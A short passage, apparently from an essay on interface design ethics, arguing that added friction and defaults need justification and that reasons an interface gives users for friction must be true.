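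This reply shows that no default is neutral, but it doesn't justify any particular friction. Someone still has to show that the added step helps the people who encounter it, and Collins and colleagues ask who should decide when to impose it and on whom. Letting users opt out doesn't justify the friction either, because if more than half of them keep whatever default the designer chose, keeping it is weak evidence of consent.

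The objection is weaker when the interface gives a reason for the friction, such as "Your forecast has no cancellation rate", and leaves the decision to the user. But the reason has to be true, and the five-question quiz shows how easily a system can give people a false one.
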